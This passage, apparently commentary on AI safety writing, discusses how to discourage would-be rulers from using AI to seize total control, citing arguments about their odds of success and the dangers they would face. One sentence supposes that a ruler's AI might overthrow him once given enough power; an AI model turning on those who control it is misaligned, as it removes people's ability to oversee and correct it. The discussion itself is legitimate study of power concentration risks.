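*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* warns its readers that people who try to control others usually provoke resistance, which worries them more, so they seek still more control. It advises readers to make contributions that will turn out well if the wider world cooperates. The advice applies to everyone "unless you're literally the US President (and maybe not even then)". This is sensible for almost all readers, but the ambitions that matter here are those of people like presidents and leading founders, who may conclude that they are the exception.

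A reader of the coups report proposed telling would-be controllers how unlikely they are to succeed. Only one person or small group can win, he wrote, so "the chance that that's you is tiny", and allies often turn on each other along the way. This should discourage anyone who would be content with a secure share of the world's wealth, but not an idealist who would rather have a 2% chance of everything than a guaranteed 1% share.

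Writers could also describe the ruler's position more fully. Accounts of a singleton tend to focus on the ruler's powers and say little about the threats he would face. He could not be sure that his AI was loyal until he had given it the power to overthrow him. Foreign governments would have reason to sabotage his data centres, and his own colleagues would have reason to remove him before he became too powerful to remove. These points are true, and they make the position less attractive without understating the danger. But much of their force depends on the AI being hard to control, so they would deter people much less if someone solved alignment, which is also when a human dictatorship would become easiest to build.
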